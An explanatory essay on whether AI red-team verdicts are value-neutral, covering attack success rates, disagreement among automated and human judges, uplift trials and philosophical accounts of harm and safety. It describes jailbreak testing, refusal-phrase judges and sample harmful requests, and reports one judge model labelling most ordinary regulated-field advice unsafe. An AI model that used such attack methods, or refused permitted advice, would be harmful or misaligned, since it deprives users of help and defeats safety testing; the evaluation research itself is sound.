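# Are AI safety red-team verdicts value-neutral findings or value judgments?

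## What is a red-team verdict, and what would make it value-neutral?

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. Testers play a hostile or careless user, and a person or program then labels the output with a verdict such as "harmful", "unsafe" or "attack succeeded". Companies cite red-team results when they launch a product, and researchers use them to rank models. A verdict resembles a test result, like a blood count. But calling an output harmful also seems to criticize the system, and people who want different things from AI may disagree about which outputs deserve criticism.

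The term "red team" comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War the enemy was the Soviet Union, hence red. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from there to cybersecurity, where red teams broke into computer systems to find weak points, and then to AI systems that generate text and images. The job changed along the way, because a team that breaks into a network can usually tell whether it got in, while a team that provokes a chatbot into writing something still has to decide whether the output was bad. The US government's definition, in an October 2023 executive order that is no longer in force, covered both tasks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) quotes the definition, which includes "flaws and vulnerabilities" alongside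 "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "undesirable system behaviors".

### One test from start to finish

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is useful because the stakes are low. A tester asks a language model to write fake news. The model writes an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is untrue. Does this count as a successful attack?

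A person or program has to judge each output against a criterion, written down or not, for what earns the label. The crudest judge in common use is a program that checks for phrases models tend to produce when they decline a request. Wan and colleagues used a list of 37, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If a response contains none of them, the program records a successful attack. The pizza headline contains none, so it counts as a success.

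A human judge using the guideline that Wan and colleagues wrote for their own labelling would mark the same headline as a failed attack. Under that guideline, a response to a grave request, such as one about weapons or hacking, counts as a success if it agrees and supplies steps, even steps that would not fully work. For lesser requests, including those for fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, and obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction do not count. Other automated judges could reach either verdict. Some are classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, and others are language models given written instructions for judging. Much depends on whether their makers told them to look for misinformation.

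Neither the phrase list nor the human made an error, since the response contains no refusal and it is hard to imagine anyone being taken in by it. Wan and colleagues describe the difference as one between instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) and harmful consequence (whether the output could hurt anyone). The joke more or less complies with the request but is harmless.

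A single label seldom gets published by itself. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. Write P for a request and R for the system's response. The judge J is then a function that takes the pair and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Over n attempts, the attack success rate is the average of the labels:

$$ASR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

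Suppose a team sends 100 requests for fake news and gets back 90 refusals, 4 believable false stories and 6 jokes of the pizza kind. The phrase list yields a rate of 10 per cent. The human judge reports 4 per cent. Both are averages of the same hundred responses. (Some judges grade on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and then the team must also pick a cutoff, the score at which a grade turns into a yes.)

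Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people can base on such numbers. For example, two jailbreaks, which are ways of rewording a forbidden request so that the system complies, might have success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. Saying that the first rate is higher is a descriptive claim about these particular trials. Saying that the gap would hold across a wider range of requests is an inferential claim, which needs statistics. Calling the first jailbreak "superior" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether the success rate captures what people should mean by "superior".

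The same distinction applies to a single label. "The judge marked this output harmful" is a record, and anyone with the log can check it. The verdict is the claim that the output is harmful, and only that claim is in dispute. It is value-neutral if somebody could establish it from the output and the evidence about it without relying on a value judgment at any step. A person with quite different values would then have no grounds in those values for rejecting it.

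### Describing and evaluating

Philosophers mostly explain "descriptive" and "evaluative" by example, because simple definitions tend to assume an answer to some disputed question. Descriptive terms are about how things are and carry no approval or disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "square", "gold", "wombat" and "beer" among them, and an example from red teaming is "contains none of these 37 phrases". Evaluative terms rate things as better or worse, or as what ought or ought not to be. Examples are "a bad meal" and, in red teaming, "an unacceptable response".

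Some evaluative concepts are thin, meaning that they convey an evaluation and little else. If a friend tells you that a colleague did something wrong, you know your friend disapproves but have almost no idea what happened. "Undesirable" is among the thinnest terms in red teaming, and Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably use it as a catch-all for whatever a test tries to elicit.

Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "rude" and "courageous", both describe and evaluate. To call someone selfish is normally to criticise him, but it is also to say that he put himself ahead of others to some marked degree. "Harmful" seems to be a thick concept too. It appears to count against an output, and it also narrows down what the output does, since a response can be dull, ungrammatical or wrong about the capital of Australia without harming anyone. Philosophers have long disputed whether the description in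 such a concept can be separated from the evaluation, and much of the case for neutral verdicts depends on the answer.

"Descriptive" does not mean "factual", since a description can be false and many philosophers hold that some evaluations are plainly true. Showing that a verdict contains a value judgment therefore does not by itself show that the verdict is a matter of opinion.

### Four places where values could enter

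The first is the choice of hazards. Somebody decided to test for fake news and not for some other failing. HarmBench, a widely used collection of 510 test behaviours, openly bases this choice on a value judgment. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) quotes its criterion, which is that the behaviours should violate laws or norms such that "most reasonable people would not want" a public model to show them.

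The criterion also has to specify whether a joke counts, and whether an output must be capable of hurting someone or it is enough that the system did not refuse.

Values may also affect how much evidence the judge requires. Even with a settled criterion, someone must decide how sure to be that no reader would take the pizza story seriously before ruling it harmless, and how many attempts must succeed, out of how many, before calling a whole system unsafe. According to an influential argument from the 1950s, the amount of evidence required should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

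The last step is deciding what to do about the result, such as whether to release, delay or retrain the model, or tell the public. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) kept this decision separate from its testing. It wrote that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and that it was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it tested.

Two of these four places cause hardly any argument. The traditional ideal of value-free science, which philosophers fully developed in the 1950s, never required scientists to be without values. As Heather Douglas describes the ideal in *Values in Science*, social and ethical values may guide which projects scientists take up and which methods they find ethically acceptable, but not what they conclude from the evidence. For example, a chemist may study a poison because she hates the firm that sells it, but her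 hatred must not affect her conclusion about how poisonous it is. Values may also guide how people later use the results. Even when scientists draw conclusions, the ideal excludes only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls contextual values, such as moral, political, and personal ones. Accuracy and simplicity are also values of a sort, and no one proposes to do without them.

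By this standard, a verdict is no less neutral because the red team picked its hazards out of concern for elections or children, or because a company acts on the results to protect its reputation. The criterion and the required evidence remain in dispute.

The older debate fits red teaming imperfectly, though. The encyclopedia takes its stages from the German sociologist Max Weber: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Required evidence belongs with accepting a hypothesis. The criterion has no stage of its own, but it is closest to gathering evidence because it fixes how the team records each output. This is perhaps why the general literature on values in science settles less about red teaming than one might hope. A chemist doesn't usually have to decide what "boiling" means before recording that a liquid boiled, but red teams constantly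 have to do something similar with "harmful".

### Evaluative, subjective, unreliable

People who distrust red-team verdicts tend to combine three separate complaints: that the verdicts are value judgments, that they are subjective, and that they are unreliable. A value judgment rates something as better or worse. A judgment is subjective if its truth depends on the standpoint of whoever makes it. It is unreliable if the label changes when nothing relevant has changed, or if it is often wrong by the very criterion it applies.

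The encyclopedia's entry on objectivity gives the example of a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another. "It feels cold to me" is subjective, but it doesn't evaluate anything. It can also be reliable, since someone who feels cold below eighteen degrees may report it every time. "This is a good kitchen knife" does evaluate the knife, but an owner's fondness for a knife doesn't make it good if it is too blunt to cut a tomato.

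Douglas gives a case from toxicology of unreliability without the other two. Researchers fed rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for signs of cancer, and toxicologists disagreed about some of the same slides. Whether a growth is malignant does not depend on who is looking, and "malignant" here is a classification of tissue. (Douglas does think that values properly bear on how sure the toxicologist should be, which is the question of required evidence again.) Similarly, in red teaming, Wan and colleagues found that an annotator may be unable to tell that the model made up a historical claim about an unfamiliar country.

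Verdicts can also be consistent and still evaluative. The eight automated judges that Wan and colleagues compared gave the same label to 928 of 1,040 outputs, but every one of their criteria could still contain a value judgment, since people who share values can agree entirely about what is wrong.

Inconsistency and dependence on values are different problems, and confusing them leads to the wrong fixes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train models, reports that harm ratings for the same dangerous content differed by 100 points when only the surface wording changed. Anyone would consider that a defect. Expert raters or better instructions might fix it, but the ratings would still be just as evaluative. Low agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings depend on values either, because raters also disagree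 when they are tired.

### The two answers

On one view, a verdict can be a neutral finding, provided that the team says beforehand what it is looking for. Chouldechova and colleagues offer the best model of this. They distinguish the fallible judge from an ideal success criterion. Where a regulation or company policy applies, they suggest treating that criterion as an expert's ruling on whether the response violates the policy. Someone who finds the policy prudish can still see that a response breaks it. Value judgments shaped the policy, as they shaped the list of hazards, but applying it need not involve new ones.

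Government testers increasingly describe their work as measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, says that many tests of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid, and it treats this as a problem for measurement science to solve. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the international network of AI safety institutes has dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name indicates that these bodies want their verdicts to be measurements, but it does not prove that the verdicts are value-neutral.

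The opposing view is that the value judgment cannot be removed from the verdict. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. They write that harmfulness is "not discovered as a fixed concept" but constructed through choices about prompts, categories and metrics. Gillespie and colleagues observe that the big AI companies readily admit their systems will produce harmful content but much more rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful. On this view, a written policy does not remove the need for that decision. For example, one of the judging prompts that Wan and colleagues tested includes an explicit rule that an output should itself be "harmful or undesirable for a public-facing LLM to output", which relies on the term the rule was supposed to define.

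Many of the choices that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe are about what to test. A defender of neutral verdicts already grants that those choices involve values, so they don't count against the defender's position. A harder case for the defender comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who treat "safety" as a contested concept and do not claim that verdicts are value-neutral. In their example, a team could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this precise criterion, whatever their values, but it is useless, and the natural explanation is that nobody has any reason to mind a hibiscus. The defender can answer that this is a reason to choose a better criterion and has no bearing on what happens when a judge applies one. An opponent will doubt that any criterion worth choosing can be stated in words as free of value judgments as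 "hibiscus".

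## How far do judges differ over the same output?

Few red teams state a criterion for harm. Wan and colleagues searched six archives and conferences in June 2025 for papers that red-team text-based language models, and found 76. Five of these developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that did the judging, and 23 gave none (some papers combined approaches). Even so, 66 of the 76 reported an attack success rate. Most had borrowed a dataset, a classifier or a judging prompt, and so adopted its criterion. One borrowed prompt has a model rate harmfulness "on a scale from 1 to 5", with little explanation beyond which end is worse.

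None of this would matter much if the borrowed judges gave the same labels.

### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues tried two attack techniques on two small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024, using 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Eight judges then assessed the same 2,080 responses: the phrase list, three classifiers (from Meta, HarmBench and OpenAI), and OpenAI's GPT-4o model with four different judging prompts. For one of the two attacks, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, without seeing the other judges' labels.

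That attack mostly failed. By the human labels it succeeded 48 times, on 4.2 per cent of requests to the older model, Llama-2, and 5.0 per cent of requests to Llama-3. The other judges' rates ran from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The HarmBench classifier found more successes against Llama-2 (4.4 against 1.9 per cent), while OpenAI's found more against Llama-3 (7.7 against 3.5), so a paper that relied on only one of them could have reached the opposite conclusion about which model was safer. The evidence for this reversal is not strong, because the HarmBench gap is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the other six judges put the two models within a point of each other. All eight judges also found the second attack far more effective than the first, so that larger difference did not depend on the choice of judge.

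All eight judges agreed on 928 outputs, and labelled 918 of those "failed". They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that humans had labelled successes, the kind a red team is looking for.

### Agreement corrected for chance

When failures are this common, the percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement. OpenAI's classifier missed 35 of the 48 human-labelled successes and flagged 45 outputs that the human marked as failures. It still matched the human on 960 of 1,040 outputs (92 per cent), but a program that labelled every output a failure would have matched on 992.

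Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of outputs on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by luck if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the human labelled 4.6 per cent of outputs "success" and the classifier labelled 5.6 per cent "success". By chance, they would both choose "success" on about 0.3 per cent of outputs and "failure" on about 90 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is about 0.903. The observed agreement of 0.923 is barely higher, so kappa is only 0.21.

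The table gives the counts and kappas that Wan and colleagues report for five of the judges. Raw agreement is calculated from those counts, and the last row shows an imaginary judge for comparison.

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Successes added | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with written rules | 9 | 8 | 98% | 0.81 |
| Meta's classifier (Llama Guard 3) | 3 | 20 | 98% | 0.79 |
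| Phrase list | 7 | 27 | 97% | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 35 | 45 | 92% | 0.21 |
| A judge that flags nothing | 48 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

The main weakness of the study is that one person supplied all the human labels, using a guideline that the same person had written after a practice round and finalized before labelling. The kappa of 0.81 therefore means that GPT-4o, given that guideline, agrees closely with one person's judgment of what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the labels as one explicit reference rather than as the truth. But the study doesn't measure how far two careful people would differ when applying the same guideline, which is the figure most relevant to a dispute over neutrality. The experiment also used only English requests from a single dataset. Because its four judging prompts differ in several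 ways at once, it can't isolate the effect of writing the rules down.

People labelling the same output can differ widely. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, human raters labelled model responses as harmful or safe. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. They disagreed on 143 of 525 responses, and a fifth rater then labelled 57 of those harmful and 86 safe.

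### Different criteria

Kappa measures how much two judges disagree, but not why. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreement over safety labels into operational failures (the judge gets the task wrong), ambiguity in the policy, and value pluralism. Disagreement caused by ignorance should be a separate category, because information can resolve it.

Much of the disagreement that Wan and colleagues found comes from judges applying different criteria. They had separated instruction compliance from harmful consequence, and the judges differ in how much they test for each. The phrase list tests mainly for compliance. HarmBench's classifier requires a successful output to be a clear example of the requested behaviour, while Meta's requires it to be unsafe in its own right. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about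 pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The Meta and OpenAI classifiers flagged the story for violence, but the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with written rules let it pass as parody. All four may have applied their own criteria correctly. Likewise, 23 of the 35 successes that OpenAI's classifier missed were responses to requests for misinformation, a category it doesn't have.

This kind of disagreement disappears if the team says which question it is asking, as Wan and colleagues recommend. But a value judgment can still settle which question to ask, so the verdict may not be value-neutral even then. Wan and colleagues' guideline, for example, requires plausible harm for fake news but not for weapons. Evidence can show whether readers would believe a fake story, but the decision to require that evidence in one case and not the other presumably rests on a view about which harms are worse.

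In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave judges criteria that were close to a single word. Six language models answered yes or no to six questions about each response, such as whether it refused, gave warnings or was safe. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which does for several judges roughly what kappa does for two. On 56 English requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, alpha was 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for safety. On another 300 requests, which sought advice or decisions in areas like finance, visas and hiring, alpha for safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although the judges' labels matched 74 per cent of the time.

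Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out from the other judges by labeling most of the advice unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, a rule the other judges evidently did not apply. Two people who split in this way might disagree about the value of professional licensing, or about how often such advice goes wrong, which is a factual question. The study has no human labels for comparison, so it cannot show which judge was right. A model's one-line explanation also does not establish what produced its label.

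### Plain error

A judge that misapplies its own criterion has made an error, whatever anyone's values are. OpenAI's classifier is given only the response, not the request, and it flags refusals that mention bombs. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that it flagged and the human did not, 32 were refusals according to the phrase list, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A refusal to explain bombs is not a successful attack by anyone's definition. These refusals account for most of Llama-3's apparent weakness under that judge.

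The best evidence about judges' errors comes from a benchmark, *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). *HarmMetric Eval* defines a response as harmful only if it contains something that is unsafe, relevant to the request, and useful for achieving it. For each request, the benchmark has four responses that meet all three conditions and eight that fail at least one, such as refusals, answers to some other request, and empty promises to help. A judge gets a perfect score of 1 if it always grades the four above the eight. Of nearly 20 judges and scoring methods, the best scored 0.823, and the best language model given a judging prompt scored 0.750.

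Much of the disagreement came from replies that promised harmful content but contained none. One widely used judging prompt includes an explicit rule that a reply which begins with "Sure" but contains nothing harmful must count as safe. Using that prompt, GPT-4o still gave such replies an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is harmful. When asked how to steal a neighbour's puppy, one model promised a step-by-step guide and stopped there. That reply scored 1.0, while a response that described actual methods of stealing pets scored 0.667. A difference in values can't explain these scores, because the prompt included the rule and the case was clear.

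Not every odd score in the benchmark is an error in this sense. With a different prompt and a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave irrelevant responses an average top score of 4.4. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's vague wording about relevance, which makes it a fault in the criterion rather than the judge. They can distinguish the two kinds of fault because they compare each label with the rules the judge was given. This comparison cannot test whether their own definition of unsafe content is neutral. The definition covers content that is "dangerous, toxic, unethical, or illegal", so the benchmark measures how faithfully a judge follows a definition that already includes an ethical standard.

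Vishnubhotla and colleagues caught errors without an answer key by checking whether each judge was consistent with itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe although it lacked them too. At least one of those labels must be wrong. They also had each judge grade ten rewordings of the same answer, and the labels often changed. This evidence is weaker because some rewordings made the recommendation more forceful or more hedged, which might reasonably change the label.

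### Missing knowledge

Some judges differ because one of them knows something the other doesn't. The first author's labels were limited in this way, since people without programming experience have to guess whether a piece of code would work. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a simple case in which one of two annotators had never come across an obscure abusive term. Explaining the term to her would probably end the disagreement.

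Knowledge is harder to separate from values when it comes from experience. In *DisaBench*, raters tended to give their highest scores to the categories of harm that matched their own disability. They may have known better than the other raters what follows from bad advice, or they may have cared more about the harm. The ratings would look the same in either case. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to give every rater the same information and see whether the gap in scores closed.

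### Different values

To attribute a disagreement to values, a study would have to rule out other explanations by showing that judges still differ when they share a criterion, apply it without mistakes, and know the same facts. None of the studies here does this, though two collected a lot of information about their judges.

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. They were asked to imagine that an AI system answered each request helpfully and accurately, so they judged requests rather than outputs. A language model had written the requests in graded steps from innocent to plainly harmful, and the researchers picked mostly from the middle, where they expected people to disagree. The researchers marked the ends of the scale with a question about the weather and a request for help in trafficking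 children, and told raters to use their own values and judgment in between.

In Li and colleagues' statistical analysis, features of the request, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, explained about 27 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model allowed traits to act in combination. For two reasons, these figures don't show that values hardly matter.

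First, the traits are mostly not values. The traits that best predicted high ratings were experience of online abuse and frequent use of social media, which might well teach a person what abuse does. Li and colleagues did give questionnaires on moral and life values, but their analysis reduced the psychological answers to three factors that they call only weakly interpretable. Second, anything all the raters have in common shows up as an effect of the request. If a hundred people all think it worse to hurt a child than to pirate a film, their shared moral view is counted in the 27 per cent attributed to the request.

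Individual raters differed in stable ways. A language model that had seen 100 of one person's ratings predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it had seen the group's average ratings instead. Some of this may come from how people use a scale. The raters in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, though their typical scores ranged from 2 to 4. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters who disagreed about an output mostly differed by one step out of five. Someone who calls an output "very harmful" may otherwise agree with someone who calls it "moderately harmful". But with a yes-or-no label, a difference of one step can change the label. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, a stricter cutoff lowered one judge's success rate from 4.6 to 1.3 per cent without changing any grades.

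In the second study, *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, rated 1,000 images made from prompts meant to provoke bad output. Each person rated about 50 images, scoring from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each one and how harmful others would find it. Wang and colleagues point out that the raters were not told who the "others" were. Men's ratings averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. A judge asked to mark an image "harmful", without being told to whom, could be answering either question.

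The raters also left 5,372 comments, which show several sources of disagreement. Some people mistakenly rated the prompt, even though the instructions told them to focus on the image. Some mistook red paint for blood. Some found a badly drawn face disturbing, while others dismissed it as a glitch. For one image whose prompt involved a racial slur, all the Black raters chose "safe" and all the other raters chose "unsafe". This is the most striking split in any of these studies, and it surely has something to do with who the raters were. But it is only one image out of a thousand, with roughly thirty raters. The Black raters may have understood the use of the word better, cared about different things, or had different "others" in mind.

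Wang and colleagues tried to detect values directly by having GPT-4o tag the moral concerns in each comment. Comments that expressed concern for others' welfare, or for purity (a moral concern tied to disgust), were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly lower agreement. But the tagging was weak. In a test reported in the published version of the paper, which used online posts that trained people had already labelled, GPT-4o found only 20 per cent of the posts about purity, and 69 per cent of the posts it tagged as being about purity were false alarms. It tagged welfare somewhat better, but neither result can show how much disagreement comes from values.

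### Why agreement would not prove neutrality

Even if better rules, better models and better-informed raters removed all the disagreement, that would not show that the verdicts were value-neutral. People also agree when they share values, so a defender of neutral verdicts could not treat the agreement like matching readings from several thermometers. To check their raters, Li and colleagues included three blatantly harmful requests, which averaged 92, and three harmless ones, which averaged 7. One of the harmful requests asked which skyscrapers would be easiest to destroy with a car bomb. The raters agreed about it at least partly because almost everyone opposes blowing up buildings.

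Majority votes can also make judges appear to agree when they don't. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines Arabic comments that three annotators labelled for sexism. Where they disagreed, the official label is the one two of them chose, and a model whose label matches the third annotator's is marked wrong.

Agreement between people and machines doesn't prove that verdicts are value-neutral either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders across a range of text-labelling studies. In the more reliable studies, the models agreed with a given person about 89% of the time on texts that the other people found clear, and 66% of the time on texts that divided them. The paper plausibly attributes this difference to ambiguity in the text or the instructions. But models learn from human writing, and if they had picked up common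 human values from it, they would also agree with a given person more often on texts where people agree with each other.

The oddest case is the top scorer in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, at 0.823. It is an old formula, originally for grading summaries, that counts how many words a response shares with a sample answer. It gives the same number whatever the values of the person running it, and it separated harmful responses from harmless ones better than any of the language models the researchers tested alongside it. It could do so because the researchers had supplied a harmful sample answer for every request.

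## Which words in a verdict carry an evaluation?

The researchers who called those sample answers harmful could have described them in other words, some of which commit the speaker to much less.

In an invented example, a tester asks a chatbot for a news story saying that a healthy small-town savings bank is about to fail, and the chatbot writes a sober, believable one. The table lists seven things a judge could write about the story, starting with the least evaluative.

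| What the judge writes | Facts that bear on it | Value judgment left over |
|---|---|---|
| "Contains no refusal phrase" | The text of the reply | None |
| "Gives what was asked" | The request and the reply | None, unless the request contains one |
| "Breaks rule 4" | The rule and the reply | None, unless the rule contains one |
| "Raises a novice's success at the task" | A trial with and without the chatbot | None, once someone has defined success |
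| "Harmful" | What the story would do to people | Which effects make a person worse off |
| "Unsafe" | How likely those effects are, and how good the evidence is | How bad each effect is, and how much risk is too much |
| "Unacceptable" | All of these, and what the alternatives would cost | Whether to put up with it |

The order fits the Canadian finding that judges agreed much better about refusal than about safety, though this is only weak support.

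### Words that facts can settle

A text search can show that the story contains no refusal phrase. A red team will usually take this as bad news, but the statement itself is not a criticism. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (2023), similarly distinguish adjectives that evaluate, such as "courageous" and "awful", from adjectives like "sunny", which people merely associate with something good. A farmer in a drought can call the sky sunny without praising it. Likewise, a developer tired of needless refusals can be glad that a reply contains none.

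"Gives what was asked" takes more skill to apply. The judge has to decide whether half a story counts as a story, or whether a story about a different bank will do. These decisions can be hard even when they don't involve values. But if the tester had asked for an offensive joke, the judge would have to decide whether the chatbot's joke was offensive, so the evaluative word in the request would carry over into the verdict.

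The same is true of rules. If rule 4 forbids invented news about real companies, the judge only has to compare the story with the rule, but if it forbids "harmful misinformation", the judge first has to decide what is harmful.

### Measuring help without calling it harm

The fourth description in the table comes from research on uplift, which is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-team exercises usually stop as soon as harmful content appears. The exercises rarely check what a determined person could have done with an ordinary web search. To find out, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a trial with at least three conditions. In one, people attempt a task with search engines and other common tools but no AI. In another, the AI attempts it alone. In the third, people and AI work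 together. The measure of uplift is then a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

If 10 per cent of readers believe false bank stories that novices write with a search engine, and 30 per cent believe those that novices write with the chatbot, then U is 3. A U of 1 would mean that the chatbot made no difference. The AI-only condition shows whether the novices added anything to what the chatbot wrote.

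Vaccaro and colleagues call their measure "harmful capability uplift", but the word "harmful" plays no part in the calculation. Someone who hoped for a run on the bank would get the same result, 3, as someone who dreaded it. Harm only guides the choice of tasks, and the same formula could be used to test whether chatbots help people bake bread. The traditional ideal of value-free science allows values to guide what scientists study, so this is about as neutral as a finding in this area gets.

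Readers can also easily read too much into U, because it doesn't show how many successes AI adds. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 15 to 75 per cent both give a U of 5, although the first adds 4 successes per hundred attempts and the second adds 60. If people without AI never succeed, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. They also allow performance to be a quality score on a subjective scale, so U depends on an evaluation if the raters have to judge how "dangerous" a plan is.

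Researchers cannot ethically test the most dangerous tasks directly, so they use safe stand-ins. They then predict from the results how the real task would go. That prediction may well be wrong, but it is about facts.

Deciding how much uplift matters is again a value judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to detect the smallest effect "of safety concern", and give a U of 5 or more as an example. But a person might be unconcerned by a fivefold rise in convincing fake restaurant reviews and alarmed by a 10% rise in the ability to start an epidemic. A trial also measures uplift for a particular system used by a particular group of people, and can take months. A red team with a thousand replies to label can't run a trial for each, so it goes back to calling them harmful.

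### What "harmful" adds

In a red-team test, usually only the testers read the bank story, and no saver loses money. The judge who calls it harmful must therefore mean something like "it would hurt someone in the right circumstances", which is also what people mean when they call a mushroom poisonous. Those circumstances have to be specified, including who reads the story, whether they believe it and what they do next, but these are factual matters, however uncertain.

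On the most familiar philosophical account of harm, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Write W for her wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes for her. Then

$$\text{harm} = W_{\text{without the event}} - W_{\text{with the event}}$$

and the event harms her if the result is above zero. Suppose a saver believes the story, closes her account early and pays a £200 penalty. The £200 is a fact. So is the claim that she would otherwise have kept it, even though nobody can observe what would have happened. To get from there to harm, the judge also needs the premise that losing £200 makes her life go worse.

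Hardly anyone would dispute that premise, so it is easy to overlook. It is easier to notice when people disagree about what makes a life go well. Suppose a chatbot reveals a woman's medical history to a stranger, who reads it and forgets it. She never finds out, and nobody treats her any differently. If wellbeing consists of pleasure and freedom from pain, she is no worse off. If it consists of getting what one wants, she is worse off, because she wanted her history to stay private. A third view is that some things, perhaps including privacy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and philosophers who hold it could also say that she is worse off. People who hold these different views can agree on every fact about the leak and still disagree about whether it left her worse off.

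Such cases are not unusual. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety research as work aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, and argue that it should cover privacy and bias as well as catastrophes. If they are right, what counts as AI safety research depends partly on a view about wellbeing.

A red team could avoid the premise by choosing a measure, such as money lost or days spent in hospital. Facts would then settle the result, but the team would have replaced "harmful" with "costs people money". Anyone asking whether the story was harmful would still have to decide whether the measure captures what matters to the people affected.

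The account has a well-known problem. If ten identical bank stories are already circulating and savers will panic anyway, the chatbot's version leaves nobody worse off than they would have been, yet many people would still call it harmful. Some philosophers respond by comparing a person's condition with her earlier one. Others drop the comparison and say that to harm someone is to put her in a bad state, such as pain. Each change handles some cases better and others worse. Neither removes the value judgment, since "worse off than before" and "a bad state" both depend on a view of what is good or bad for a person.

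All these accounts concern what is bad for somebody, which is different from what is wrong. A burglar is worse off in prison, but the police may have done nothing wrong in putting him there. So a judge who calls an output harmful in this sense has made a value judgment but has not condemned the output.

### "Unsafe" and "unacceptable"

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety depends on the severity of a possible harm, its probability, and how uncertain people are about their estimates. Engineers often treat safety as the opposite of risk and measure risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, which leaves out that uncertainty. Two chatbots might each have an estimated one in ten thousand chance of giving a dangerous reply, with the first estimate based on millions of trials and the second a guess based on an older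 model. Most people would hesitate to call the second chatbot as safe as the first, even though the estimated risks are equal.

The probability of harm is a factual matter, and the quality of the evidence mostly is too. Severity involves an evaluation, because a judge must decide what counts as harm and then rank different harms, such as a ruined reputation and a broken leg. Calling a system simply "unsafe" also requires a cutoff, and measurement alone can't determine how much risk is too much. Nobody has to rank the harms if one chatbot is less likely than another to cause each harm on a list and the evidence about both is equally good. The first chatbot is then safer with respect to that list, but real systems seldom differ this consistently.

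Möller also argued that risk and safety are thick concepts with an objective side. A rotten bridge is unsafe even if everyone who crosses it feels secure. People can be mistaken about safety, and engineers can correct them. The engineers still make a value judgment when they count a fall from a bridge as a harm, but they don't have to argue for it. When a chatbot writes erotic fiction, people do argue about whether the result is a harm.

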